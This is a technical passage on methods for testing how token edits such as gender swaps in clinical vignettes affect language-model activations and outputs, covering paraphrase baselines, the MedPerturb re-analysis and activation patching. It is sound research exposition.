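Before the first layer, Δh at the edited token is the difference between the embeddings of "woman" and "man". A large value there confirms that the edit was applied, but swapping any two words would also give a large value. The embedding makes up less of the vector in later layers. In GPT-2 Medium, *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) found that the part of the vector due to the token itself stayed at a length of about 3.1, while the part added from context grew from 6.3 near the start to 9.7 in the last layers.

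The effect on later tokens does not have to fade steadily with distance. Luick gave models a sequence of 64 random tokens, repeated once. After a small change to one token, the effect at later positions peaked 63 tokens later, just before that token's second appearance, where the model predicts it. In the vignette, the effect may likewise be larger at a pronoun than at words closer to the edit, so it is worth measuring every position after the edit.

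An edit's effect at the read-out position depends on the layer. Busigin and Pinter split words into three tokens and changed one of them. The state at the last token had received most of the effect by layer 5 when they changed the first token, and by layer 3 when they changed the middle one. In a vignette with 50 tokens between the edit and the read-out position, measuring only an early layer could miss an effect that arrives later. An effect can also disappear in later layers. Guda rotated the high-variance part of the residual stream by more than 90° at an early layer, and by the second-to-last layer most models had restored it to within about a degree of its original direction.

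Even a complete set of measurements at one position leaves something out, because later layers can still draw on the other positions. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) makes this explicit. Write ψ(h; K) for the model's output given the vector h at the last position of some layer and everything else, K, that later layers use. Then

ψ(h′; K′) − ψ(h; K) = [ψ(h′; K′) − ψ(h; K′)] + [ψ(h; K′) − ψ(h; K)].

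The first bracket is the effect of changing the last position's vector, and the second is the effect of the changes at other positions. A small Δh at "is" in layer 15 limits only the first effect. The edit may still change the vector at "is" in layer 20, when attention moves information about the edit there from "man" or from a pronoun.

Averaging activations over positions removes the need to choose one position, but it dilutes a change at a single token. The first token can also dominate the average. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that its activations can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. Suppose that a prompt has 50 tokens, the first with a vector of length 10,000 and the rest with similar vectors of length 20, and that an edit moves one of the shorter vectors by 10 units, half its length. The average then moves by about 0.1% of its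 length, or by about 1% if the researcher leaves out the first token.

The other problem is that averages of long texts look alike. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, treat each token's vector as a shared part plus independent noise. For two unrelated texts of n tokens each, the expected cosine between their averages is then about

1 / (1 + ρ/n),

where ρ is the squared length of the noise divided by that of the shared part. With ρ = 1, this is 0.5 for single tokens and 0.98 for texts of 50 tokens. The tokens of a real text are not independent, so the formula exaggerates, but the effect shows up in real models too. In four models trained on code, a difference in token count alone explained 52 to 75% of the variation in how similar other programming languages seemed to Python.

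### When the edit changes the number of tokens

If "man" is token 9 and its replacement is tokens 9 and 10, the next word, "comes", moves from position 10 to position 11. A script that compares matching positions will then compare "comes" with the second token of the replacement, and every later comparison will also be off by one. The result looks like a very large effect that spreads through the rest of the prompt.

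For tokens after the edit, the researcher can avoid this by counting from the end of the prompt. For the edited word itself, the natural choice is its last token, the only one of its tokens that can draw on the whole word. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses this rule to compare models with different tokenizers. It matches runs of tokens that decode to the same string, then takes the activation at the last token of each run, for example at "9" when one tokenizer splits "1989" into "198" and "9".

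Prompts that differ in several places need more reference points. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses the section headings of its prompts as anchors and interpolates between them. If a section runs from position a to b in one prompt and from a′ to b′ in the other, position p corresponds to

p′ = a′ + (p − a)(b′ − a′) / (b − a),

rounded to a whole number. With a section from 20 to 30 in one prompt and 20 to 35 in the other, position 24 corresponds to 26. This works for moving activations between matching regions, which is what the paper does. It works less well for measuring distance, because tokens 24 and 26 may be different words, and the distance between them would then include that difference.

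Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by padding their instructions to equal length and ending every prompt with the same untrained token, where they record the activations. The added token does not change any earlier activations, but the model now continues from it instead of from "is".

Even after alignment, an extra token still increases the distance between the tokens before the edit and those after it, which can change the activations when the meaning stays the same. The simplest solution is to use replacements with the same number of tokens as the original. If that is impossible, the edits used for comparison should add the same number of tokens as the edit being tested.

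### The reference distribution

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) compares how much swapping a token changes the output with how much repeated answers to the original prompt vary. That comparison would be of little use for activations, which vary so little between runs that nearly every edit would exceed the variation. Comparing the edit with other replacements for the same word works better. The researcher replaces "man" with many other words, one at a time, and records the same measures for each.

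These words should form three separate groups. Near-synonyms, such as "gentleman" and "guy", show how far the vector moves when the meaning hardly changes. Random words of similar frequency show how far it moves after an arbitrary change. Other words that change the target feature, such as "lady", show whether "woman" is typical of such edits.

An automatic search for near-synonyms can also return words with different meanings. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) replaced tokens with the most similar ones in the embedding table of BERT, an older language model. The closest tokens to "ashamed" included "embarrassed" but also "proud". A similar search for "man" could easily return "woman", which belongs in a different group.

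The random words should fit the sentence. *Layer by Layer* (2025) draws replacements uniformly from the whole vocabulary, which keeps the number of tokens constant but produces text such as "produced on May NaCl". Almost any sensible edit will look small compared with such replacements. Common singular nouns for people, such as "teacher" or "farmer", are a fairer comparison for "woman".

Two findings support matching frequency. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines between BERT's vectors understate how similar people judge frequent words to be. Conti and colleagues found that replacing a rare token moved BERT's representations further than replacing a common one. However, their result concerns the frequency of the original word, and the larger movement may occur because rare words lack close neighbours to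 replace them with. Neither study shows how much the replacement's frequency matters in current models, so matching is a precaution.

The edit and the substitutions must also match in position, number of changed tokens and context length. A token closer to the read-out position can affect it in earlier layers, as the split words showed. Changing five tokens is likely to move the vector more than changing one, and changes in the output also tend to grow with the share of tokens edited. In a longer text, attention is divided among more tokens, which may be why von Strauss's co-Lipschitz estimates fall with length. Using the same prompt for the edit and all the substitutions keeps context length and position the same.

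With N substitutions, the rank of the edit is

R = (1 + number of substitutions with a smaller distance) / (N + 1).

A value near 0 means that almost all the other words moved the vector further than the edit did, and a value near 1 means that almost none did. The rank applies to one prompt, so the researcher should repeat the comparison on many vignettes. If the researcher measures the edit at the layer where its effect is largest, each substitution must also be measured at the layer where its own effect is largest. Otherwise, the comparison will overstate the edit's effect.

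### The vignette in numbers

All numbers in this example are invented. Changing "man" to "woman" moves the vector at "is" by a relative distance of 0.06. The median distance for 200 other single-word substitutions is 0.11, and 19 of them move the vector less than the edit does. The edit's rank is therefore 20/201, or about 0.10. With 200 substitutions, the sampling error in this rank is about 0.02.

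The groups show why the rank is so low:

| Replacements for "man" | Number | Median distance | Smaller than the edit | Rank of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 12 | 0.055 | 7 | 0.62 |
| Random words of similar frequency | 176 | 0.115 | 8 | 0.05 |
| Other words for a woman | 12 | 0.07 | 4 | 0.38 |

The edit moves the vector much less than a random word would, but about as much as a near-synonym would. This makes sense because "man" and "woman" are both common nouns for an adult and differ in little besides gender. We would expect a precise edit to rank low, so a low rank doesn't show that the edit failed to change the representation of gender.

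Movement along the target direction is a clearer measure. The edit moves the activations 4% of the way from one class mean to the other, while changing every gender cue moves them 92% of the way. The 92% also shows that the direction tracks gender in this vignette. If changing every cue had moved the activations only 5% of the way, the edit's 4% might have meant that the direction was wrong.

Swapping every gendered word in this vignette would change the patient's medical risk as well as the patient's gender. The instructions in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which tests how models triage patients, are to swap all gendered words in a text, including "father" and "mother". Here, that would turn a father's heart attack at 61 into a mother's. Doctors usually count a parent's heart disease as early, and so as a risk factor, if it began before 55 in a father or 65 in a mother. The full swap should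 therefore change only "man" and the four pronouns. Its total size needs its own reference distribution, made by changing five words in the same places.

Total size and movement along the target direction have a simple relation:

s = (‖Δh‖ / ‖g‖) · cos(Δh, g).

Suppose the vector at "is" has length 100 and the gap between the class means has length 20. The edit then moves the vector by 6 units, which could cover at most 30% of the gap. It covers 4%, or 0.8 units, so nearly all of its movement is in other directions. An edit of the same size that moved the vector straight along g would have the same rank of 0.10 but cover 30% of the gap. A random word that moved the vector by 11 units might cover none of the gap.

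The total size of the activation change measures how much the edit disturbed the activations compared with changes to other words. Movement along the target direction measures what fraction of the intended change the edit produced, which is π in the relation δ = πβ. Here π is 4%, too small for an unchanged diagnosis to show that gender hardly matters.

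## Experiments on outputs: target edits compared with harmless rewording

Researchers who can't read a model's activations can still compare how an edit and other token changes affect its answers. Yang and colleagues did this for edits to gender, race, age and writing style. In most of their tests, the edit changed the answers no more than a harmless rewording of about the same size did.

### Every edit is a compound treatment

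Their argument comes from medical statistics. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, consider an operation that any of three surgeons might perform. If the result depends on the surgeon, "the effect of surgery" has no single value for a given patient. Write Y(a, k) for the patient's outcome under treatment a in version k. The outcome of a treatment is well defined only if

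Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for all versions k and k′,

a condition known as treatment variation irrelevance. It can hold for one outcome and fail for another. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) gives "prevention of obesity" as an example of a treatment with many possible implementations.

"Make the patient female" is also such a treatment. A researcher can change only the word "man", change all five gendered words, or add a sentence that states the patient's gender. Each of these edits is a precise change of tokens, but they may affect the model's answer differently.

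One solution is to study a single version and claim nothing about the others. Another is to try several versions and show that the effect is stable across them. A third is to estimate the average effect over versions, which is sometimes what people need. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that if a policy favors surgery over radiation, not every patient can have the best surgeon, so the average over surgeons is the relevant number.

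Yang and colleagues use a variant of the third approach. They measure how much the answers change when only the wording changes, then test whether the target edit changes them more. They acknowledge that the result is an average over the particular edits they made, not the effect of gender itself.

### Gender swaps in medical exam questions

The 919 exam questions come from the MedQA benchmark, excluding those for which gender matters clinically. GPT-5.2 produced the paraphrases by rewording one randomly chosen sentence in each question. The flip rates of 14.9% for the gender swap (about 137 questions) and 14.1% for the paraphrase (about 130) come from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

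A 70-billion-parameter version gave a different result. It changed its answer less often overall, but more often after the gender swap (7.4%) than after the paraphrase (6.0%), with a p-value of 0.038. A more sensitive measure, described below, gave a p-value of 0.016. Neither meets the threshold of 0.0125 needed to correct for the experiment's four tests, so this is weak evidence that the gender swap affects the larger model more than rewording alone does.

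The result for the smaller model is not strong evidence against a gender effect either. A one-sided p-value of 0.272 for a difference of about 0.8 percentage points implies a standard error of roughly 1.25 points. The 95% interval for the difference is then about −1.7 to 3.2 points, and the upper end would be a fifth of all the flips after the gender swap.

### Matching the number of changed tokens

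A paraphrase is a fair comparison only if it changes about as much text as the edit does. To show this, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase 100 patient descriptions, changing 5, 10, 20, 40 or 60% of the tokens. They then asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed resources such as a test or referral.

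As the share of tokens changed increased from 5% to 60%, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% for the first question and from 5% to 13% for the second. It stayed flat for the third, where the model answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 original descriptions. A gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens would therefore look harmless next to a paraphrase that changes 20%, and a heavy rewrite would look harmful next to a light paraphrase.

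The share of changed tokens is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one token sequence into the other, divided by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 has up to 50 attempts to produce a harmless rewording whose share is within half a percentage point of the target edit's. If it fails, the researchers use the attempt with the closest share that does not exceed the target edit's.

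One of their examples is a 58-token message from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, and so does the matched paraphrase, which replaces "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of the pain.

For the gender edits to these descriptions, 196 of 200 paraphrases came within the tolerance. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 did, and the others fell short by 27 points on average.

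The method matches the paraphrase to the target edit only in the amount of change. In the exam questions, the paraphrase is confined to one sentence, while a gender swap can alter pronouns throughout the text. The effect of changing a token also depends on its position and on the word, so a paraphrase of equal size is only an approximate match.

### A paired test on probabilities

The flip rate ignores any change in probability that leaves the answer the same. For their main test, Yang and colleagues compare the model's probabilities for the possible answers before the edit (P) and after it (Q). If M is the average of the two distributions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

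JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)], summed over the answer options k. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. When the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the divergence is 0.021.

For each prompt i, they then compute

Δ_i = JSD(original, target edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

and use a one-sided paired t-test to see whether the average of Δ_i is above zero. Pairing helps because some cases are close calls, where any edit changes the probabilities a lot. Both divergences are large for such a case, and subtracting one from the other removes much of what they have in common.

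They used simulations to compare the measures' power, meaning the chance of detecting a real effect. They started from the models' actual log-odds for the original prompts, simulated two edits by adding random noise, and gave one of the edits extra noise. For the clinic question, the divergence test detected moderate amounts of extra noise almost every time. The flip rate detected the same amounts in about 5% of simulations, which is its false alarm rate when there is no effect. The simulation favours the divergence somewhat, because it draws each "yes" or "no" at random from the probabilities, which adds noise to the flip rate but not to the divergence.

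The divergence also has a drawback, because it measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose a gender swap lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 0.3 for every patient, while a paraphrase raises them by 0.3 for half the patients and lowers them by the same amount for the rest. The average divergences will be about the same, even though only the gender swap pushes the answers in one direction.

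### The re-analysis of MedPerturb

The 100 patient descriptions come from *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), for which Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to swap each patient's gender, remove all gender markers, add hedging ("uncertain") or add exclamations and intensifiers ("colorful"). Four models and 36 medical students then answered the three questions about home care, clinic visits and resources.

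Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability by mutual information, which is high when the answers before an edit predict the answers after it. Mutual information was lower for the models than for the medical students on nearly all measures, and the researchers concluded that gender and style edits influence models more than human experts.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Llama 3.1 models and compared each edit with a matched paraphrase. They ran 120 tests, covering four edits, three questions, five measures and two models. After correction for multiple testing, 5 were significant, all for the colorful style in the 8-billion-parameter model. That edit changed the answer about home care 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question in either model.

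The results for the style edits depend heavily on the baseline. When the baseline was adding a fixed sentence at the start ("A family member came with me to the appointment."), several effects of the uncertain and colorful styles became significant, including some in the 70-billion-parameter model. But these style edits typically change more than half the tokens, far more than adding one sentence does. The gender edits were not significant against this baseline either.

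These results weaken the claim that the models were responding to gender, but not the claim that they are less stable than clinicians. A model that changes its answer after any rewording may still be less reliable than a medical student whose answer stays the same. Testing this would require giving the paraphrases to medical students too, which Yang and colleagues did not do.

None of the 120 tests is directional, either. If swapping patients from male to female made the models slightly more likely to recommend home care, and paraphrases moved the answers by the same amount in random directions, none of the five measures would distinguish the swap from the paraphrases.

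### Why sampling noise is too low a bar

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Some researchers remove this randomness. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds a phrase about the patient's background to a medical case and makes the model always choose its most likely output. Any difference in the answer then comes from the added text, but an added phrase about something irrelevant might also change the answer.

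For each of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt and tested whether answers to the original and edited prompts differed more than repeated answers to one prompt would. The difference was significant in 14 combinations, but only 2 of these were also significant in the comparison with paraphrases, both for the colorful style in the smaller model.

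The 12 that dropped out include two gender swaps in the 70-billion-parameter model. For the home-care question, the swap changed the answers by almost the same amount in both models (average divergences of 0.0201 and 0.0192). The change was significant only in the larger model, whose repeated answers vary less. Whether an edit passes this test therefore depends partly on how consistent the model's answers are.

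The drop from 14 to 2 comes only partly from the better baseline. The noise test uses sampled answers and only has to show that two sets of answers differ. The paraphrase test has to show that one difference is larger than another, and it takes two of its five measures from exact probabilities and the other three from a majority vote of three sampled answers. Yang and colleagues point this out but don't try to separate the causes.

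### A positive and a negative control

A test that almost never finds an effect may be too strict. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the gendered words and asked "Is this patient male?". The swap flipped the answer more often than the paraphrase did, by 84 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter model and 96 points in the 70-billion-parameter model. The difference was significant on all five measures in both models.

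The negative control kept the question about gender but made the patient one year older, for example 29 instead of 28. In the smaller model, one of the five measures was barely significant (p = 0.046, without correction for multiple tests), and in the larger model the change had little effect. The method therefore rarely gives a false positive for a trivial edit.

However, the positive control shows only that the method can detect an effect that reverses nearly every answer, and a gender bias in medical decisions would probably be far smaller.

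### A gender effect in short biographies

The experiment with biographies of professors and nurses, which come from a collection called Bias-in-Bios, provides a harder test. Because Yang and colleagues expected a particular bias, they could use a directional test. They fitted the regression

change in log-odds of "professor" = β · d + error,

where d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and the change is relative to the paraphrased biography.

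β was −0.49 in Qwen3-32B and −0.52 in Qwen3-8B, with p-values far below 10⁻²⁰. For a biography that the model considers equally likely to describe a professor or a nurse, a shift of half a unit lowers the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But few biographies are that close, so the flip rate hardly changed. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the flip rate for Qwen3-8B was no longer significant (p = 0.093), while the divergence and the regression still were.

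This experiment also shows that the MedPerturb re-analysis could easily have missed a real effect. In Qwen3-32B, the average divergence was 0.005 higher after a gender swap than after a paraphrase. With 4,472 biographies, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁵, which corresponds to a t-statistic of about 8. Since the t-statistic grows with the square root of the sample size, 100 cases with the same variability would give a t-statistic of about 1.2, or a p-value of 0.12. The significance threshold for MedPerturb was 0.004, so its divergence test would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting an effect like this one.

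### Demographic profiles in other decisions

DiscrimEval (Tamkin et al., 2023) tests a model's yes-or-no decisions about people with different demographic profiles. Yang and colleagues used 70 of its scenarios and compared 14 profiles with that of a white 60-year-old man. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, and describing them as 100 years old lowered it by 0.72. But none of the 14 profiles had a significant effect in either model tested when compared with matched paraphrases.

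Yang and colleagues stress that the result holds even for their most sensitive measures, but those measures don't capture direction. An average shift of 1.00 is signed, so it is large only if most scenarios move the same way or a few move very far. If paraphrases move individual answers just as far but in both directions, their average shift will be near zero even though the divergences match. Comparing the signed shifts after profile changes and after paraphrases would show whether this happens. They don't report that comparison because their regression doesn't apply as directly when several categories are compared with one reference profile.

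Rewording can also push answers in one direction. Q-Pain is a set of 50 cases about pain treatment, with the patient's race and gender filled in. When Yang and colleagues repeated the original study with GPT-2 Large, the probability of refusing treatment differed significantly between demographic groups in 5 of 28 comparisons. Paraphrases changed the same probability significantly in 18 of 28, including 4 of those 5. But Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of change against zero, not against each other, so the demographic effects could still have been larger than the paraphrasing effects.

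### Sham text of the same length

An edit that adds or removes whole paragraphs needs a different kind of control. Du (2026), in *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant paragraphs and gives them to a model along with a question. Du changed the paragraphs for 1,190 questions that the model Qwen3-4B had answered wrongly. In 600 cases, the paragraphs lacked information needed for the answer, and adding it corrected 197 (33%). Deleting irrelevant paragraphs corrected 162 of the 1,190 (14%).

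These edits change the length of the prompt as well as its content. In a separate sample, adding the missing text lengthened the prompt by about 57 tokens on average, and deleting irrelevant text shortened it by about 451. The model might have done better after a deletion simply because the prompt was shorter.

In that sample, Du therefore used sham text. The sham version replaced the missing information with the same number of text blocks from other questions, screened automatically to exclude any that implied the answer. It replaced the irrelevant paragraphs with other text that had the same number of tokens at the same positions. Matched prompts differed in length by less than 0.2 tokens on average.

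With length and position controlled in this way, the effect was 22.3 percentage points (95% interval 18.1 to 26.7) for adding the missing information and 10.1 points (7.7 to 12.6) for removing irrelevant text. Changes in length or position therefore do not fully explain the improvements. The main experiment used different questions, so subtracting 22.3 from 33 does not give the share due to length.

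The shams do not control for topic, because text from another question is about a different subject and also lacks the answer. A stricter sham would be a paragraph on the same subject that omits the necessary fact.

Sham text is a suitable control when an experiment adds a sentence about the patient, as the clinical audit above did. For example, the sham text could be an equally long sentence in the same place about the clinic's opening hours. A paraphrase is a suitable control for an edit that replaces words, because it changes the wording but keeps the information.

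### When the harmless edit changes the meaning

The comparison assumes that paraphrases preserve meaning, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a clinical text is certain to do so. In their examples, a "fairly intense ache" may sound worse than a "somewhat intense ache", and a longer paraphrase of the same message changes "Should I be worried?!" to "should I be worried or consider this urgent?". Adding a mention of urgency is not harmless when the task is to decide whether the patient should see a doctor.

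If some paraphrases change the answer for good medical reasons, the baseline is too high because it includes effects unrelated to wording. The test will then miss some real effects of gender, but it is less likely to produce false positives.

Even with perfect paraphrases as the baseline, the new information in an edit may affect the output when the edit's total effect is no larger than the baseline. The total combines the effect of the new information with that of the new wording. Suppose that paraphrases move a model's log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.5. A gender swap might also produce 0.5, made up of 0.3 from the wording and 0.4 from gender, since independent contributions add as squares (0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5²). Gender would then account for most of the swap's effect. The wording of a gender swap could plausibly have a smaller effect than that of a paraphrase because the swap often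 replaces one common word with another of the same grammatical type, which may disturb the model less than a new phrase.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In the vignette, the clash between "woman" and the male pronouns could make the edit's effect exceed the baseline even if gender itself has no influence on the output.

### What an output comparison leaves open

Both studies measure δ, the effect of an edit on the output, in the relation δ = πβ. A better baseline improves the estimate of δ but does not determine π, so the null results for gender do not show whether the edits changed the representation.

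The positive control doesn't resolve this question either, because asking about the patient's gender changes the prompt. Du likewise notes that the sham comparison is about behaviour and does not identify an internal mechanism.

Measurements on other texts suggest that demographic information often does reach the activations. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) trained probes to distinguish between paired texts that differ in a demographic marker. The probes still separated the texts almost perfectly after a language model paraphrased them, with an AUC of 0.984 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B. However, the distance between the two groups fell from 8.3 to 2.8 standard deviations, so measurements on templated texts can greatly overstate the effect of an edit on ordinary prose.

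The paraphrases in that study had to keep the demographic word, so the probes may have detected the word rather than a representation of the person. The study also used different texts and models from the MedPerturb re-analysis. To find out why gender made so little difference in the re-analysis, researchers would have to record the activations for the same patient descriptions and compare them with activations for null edits.

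## Experiments on activations: replacing the internal state directly

Activation patching tests directly whether the model uses its representation of gender. A researcher runs one prompt, replaces part of the model's internal state with the corresponding state from another prompt, and measures how the output changes. Recording activations does not show whether the model uses the representation, and comparing outputs leaves open whether an edit changed it at all.

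### Activation patching step by step

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the state at "is" in layer 15 affects the diagnosis. The original vignette describes a man. The edited version changes "man" and all four pronouns, so it consistently describes a woman. The experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the original prompt and record the output, for example the log-odds of a heart attack (y_orig).
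2. Run the edited prompt, record its output (y_edit), and save the vector at "is" in layer 15.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the vector at "is" in layer 15 with the saved one. Let the remaining layers compute as usual and record the output (y_patch).

The share of the output difference that the patch restores is

share = (y_patch − y_orig) / (y_edit − y_orig).

In a made-up example, the log-odds are 2.0 for the original prompt, 1.2 for the edited prompt and 1.6 after the patch. The share is −0.4 / −0.8 = 0.5, so the inserted vector alone produces half of the edit's effect. A share of 0 means the patch has no effect, and a negative share means it moves the output in the opposite direction from the edit. A share above 1 is possible if other parts of the edited prompt counteract the vector's effect.

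The shares for different positions need not add up to 1. If two positions carry the gender signal and either is enough to change the diagnosis, patching either one alone restores the whole effect, so the shares add up to 2. If both are needed, patching either one alone restores nothing. Reverse patching, which inserts the original vector into the edited prompt, distinguishes these cases. Patching one position this way removes none of the effect if either signal is enough, and all of it if both are needed.

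Patching every position in a layer reproduces the edited run exactly, because the later layers receive no other input. This is a good check of the software, but it doesn't show where the signal is.

### Telling an unchanged state from an unused one

Suppose changing only "man" to "woman" leaves the diagnosis the same. Either the edit did not change the gender signal at "is", or it did and the signal does not affect the diagnosis. We can't tell which by patching in the state from this edit, because the patch would have no effect in either case. The formula does not work either, since its denominator is close to zero.

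The researcher therefore needs a state in which the gender signal has clearly changed. In the invented example used earlier, the one-word edit moved the activation 4% of the way along the target direction, and changing every gender cue moved it 92% of the way. The state from the full swap is a suitable one to insert. Together with the measured movement from the one-word edit, the result of this patch gives four possibilities:

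| Movement from the one-word edit | Output after inserting the full-swap state | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Changes | The edit did not change the state enough to test its effect |
| Large | Stays the same | The state changed, but this output does not depend on it at this position and layer |
| Small | Stays the same | The edit failed, and a successful one would probably not have changed the output through this state |
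| Large | Changes | Another effect of the edit may have cancelled the change |

Ahsan and colleagues patched a gender signal into the model's activations at the last prompt token, and the output changed. An edit to the input that did not change that signal would not have tested its effect.

The inserted vector also contains everything else that differs between the two prompts at that position, so a changed output is not proof that gender was responsible. A narrower patch replaces only the component along the target direction g:

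h_new = h + [(h′ − h) · g / ‖g‖²] g,

where h is the original vector and h′ the one from the full swap. This is only as good as the direction, which has the same limits as a probe. Any patch can also disrupt the computation, so researchers compare it with controls such as a patch from another prompt that leads to the same answer.

### A suggestion added to the prompt

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) used patching to follow the effect of an added sentence. They gave two models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, stories about complicated moral situations and asked whether the story's author was in the wrong. In the edited prompt, a sentence just before the question gave the user's opinion that the author was in the wrong.

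This lowered the models' agreement with an online community's verdicts from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. In samples of 500 responses to the edited prompt, a keyword search followed by manual checking found that only 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek mentioned the suggestion.

Two sampled responses can differ in every sentence, which makes their activations hard to compare. Im and colleagues therefore generated a response to each prompt, then ran each response after both prompts. At every token of the response, they compared the model's probabilities for the next token. Their measure of recovery is

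recovery = 1 − L / D,

where D is the average KL divergence between the two prompts' next-token probabilities and L is the divergence that remains after the patch. Recovery is 1 if the patch reproduces the other prompt's probabilities and 0 if it makes no difference. It is negative if the patch moves the probabilities further away.

To decide where to patch, they trained a small network to adjust the activations in a middle layer so that the output matched that of the other prompt. The adjustments that mattered most were often at the question, or at spaces, line breaks and punctuation in the response. They then tested these locations by inserting activations the model had computed for the other prompt.

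Patching the question and the filler tokens together recovered 16.2% of the difference in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Patching only the filler tokens recovered 11.4% in Gemma, and patching only the question recovered 11.3% in DeepSeek. These patches recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens.

The question has the same wording in both prompts and comes after the suggestion, so any difference in its activations must come from the edited part of the prompt. The patches show that such differences affect the output, but more than 80% of the effect remained unexplained, and the study covers one suggestion and one kind of task. It also did not test an irrelevant sentence of the same length, so part of the effect could come from adding any sentence.

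A small distance between two states, by the measures described earlier, does not guarantee similar outputs. When Im and colleagues trained the small network to reproduce the other prompt's activations instead of its output, it came closer to those activations but recovered less of the output difference. In DeepSeek, recovery fell from 47.8% to 20.4%, and in Gemma it could become negative. The size of the adjustment at a token also only roughly predicted the effect of removing it, with a median rank correlation of 0.36 in Gemma and 0.53 in DeepSeek.

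### Patches that come too late

Where a patch works depends on the layer. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next. A typical conversation consists of the question "Is chess a sport?", a fixed answer of "Yes" or "No", and a second question, "Is chess physically demanding?". The two versions differ in only one token, so all differences in later activations come from that token. The experiment covered 22 models and 3,600 pairs of questions.

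For each pair, the effect κ is the log-odds of "Yes" to the second question after a first answer of "Yes", minus the log-odds after "No". Armstrong patched the "Yes" state into the "No" conversation at the answer token, one layer at a time. Some pairs have effects close to zero, which would make individual ratios unstable, so the share comes from a regression line through the origin:

share = Σ κ_patch κ / Σ κ²,

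where κ_patch is the change that the patch produces. At the embedding, the patch is the same as changing the word, so the share should be 1. The measured values were 0.996 to 1.011, which confirms that the procedure worked.

In the Qwen models, the share stayed near 1 through the first 35 to 65% of the layers and then fell steeply. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, it began to fall after 15 to 30% of the layers and declined gradually. By the layers where the share fell, later positions had already received information about the answer through attention. A patch at the answer token changes only what later layers read from that token, so it can't remove information already copied to other positions.

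The information remains at the answer token even in late layers, where patching that token has lost most of its effect. For each question, Armstrong took the difference between the "Yes" and "No" states at that token. The similarity between two questions' differences predicted how strongly one answer would affect the other, up to the last layer. A researcher who examined only this token in a late layer would find a clear signal but little effect from a patch, and might wrongly conclude that the model had never used the information.

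In the vignette, a patch at "man" in layer 25 may therefore fail because the pronouns and "is" already hold the relevant information. A patch at "is" in layer 2 may fail because the information has not reached that position yet. Researchers need to test several layers at both the edited word and later positions before concluding that the model doesn't use a state.

Removing information at one token in one layer can also leave much of its effect in place. Armstrong estimated a single direction that the "Yes" and "No" states shared across topics. Removing variation along this direction at the answer token in one layer left 16 to 88% of the effect. Removing it at every position, across the range of layers where information from the answer reaches later tokens, left at most 17%. Removing a random direction in the same way left 75 to 106%.

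Such a broad intervention can damage the model. In Gemma-2-27B, it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, to 15.4 times its normal value. When Armstrong left the first token alone, perplexity rose by only 10%. The first token is usually an attention sink, so disturbing it can affect the whole computation. If the output changes after an intervention on that token, the cause may be this damage rather than the loss of the target information.

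The same state can also have opposite effects in different contexts. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the first answer pulled the second in the same direction in 12% of pairs with a system prompt to answer as a survey respondent, and in 81% with a system prompt to be a helpful assistant. If a gender signal raises the probability of a diagnosis in some vignettes and lowers it in others, the average effect of a patch can be near zero even though the signal affects the probability in each one.

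### Flat outputs and sharp boundaries

The relation δ = πβ treats the effect of a representation as proportional to its change. Experiments from 2024 suggest that this can fail badly. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, replaced the vector at the last position after the first layer with a mixture of the vectors from two prompts,

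h(α) = A + α(B − A),

where A and B are the two vectors and α runs from 0 to 1 in small steps. They then measured how far the final-layer vector moved from its original value.

In Qwen2-0.5B, the result depended on how similar the prompts were. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output barely changed as α increased, then jumped, then stayed almost flat again. For two sentences about "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed nearly in proportion to α. Janiak and colleagues describe the flat parts as stable regions, where the activations can change with little effect on the output.

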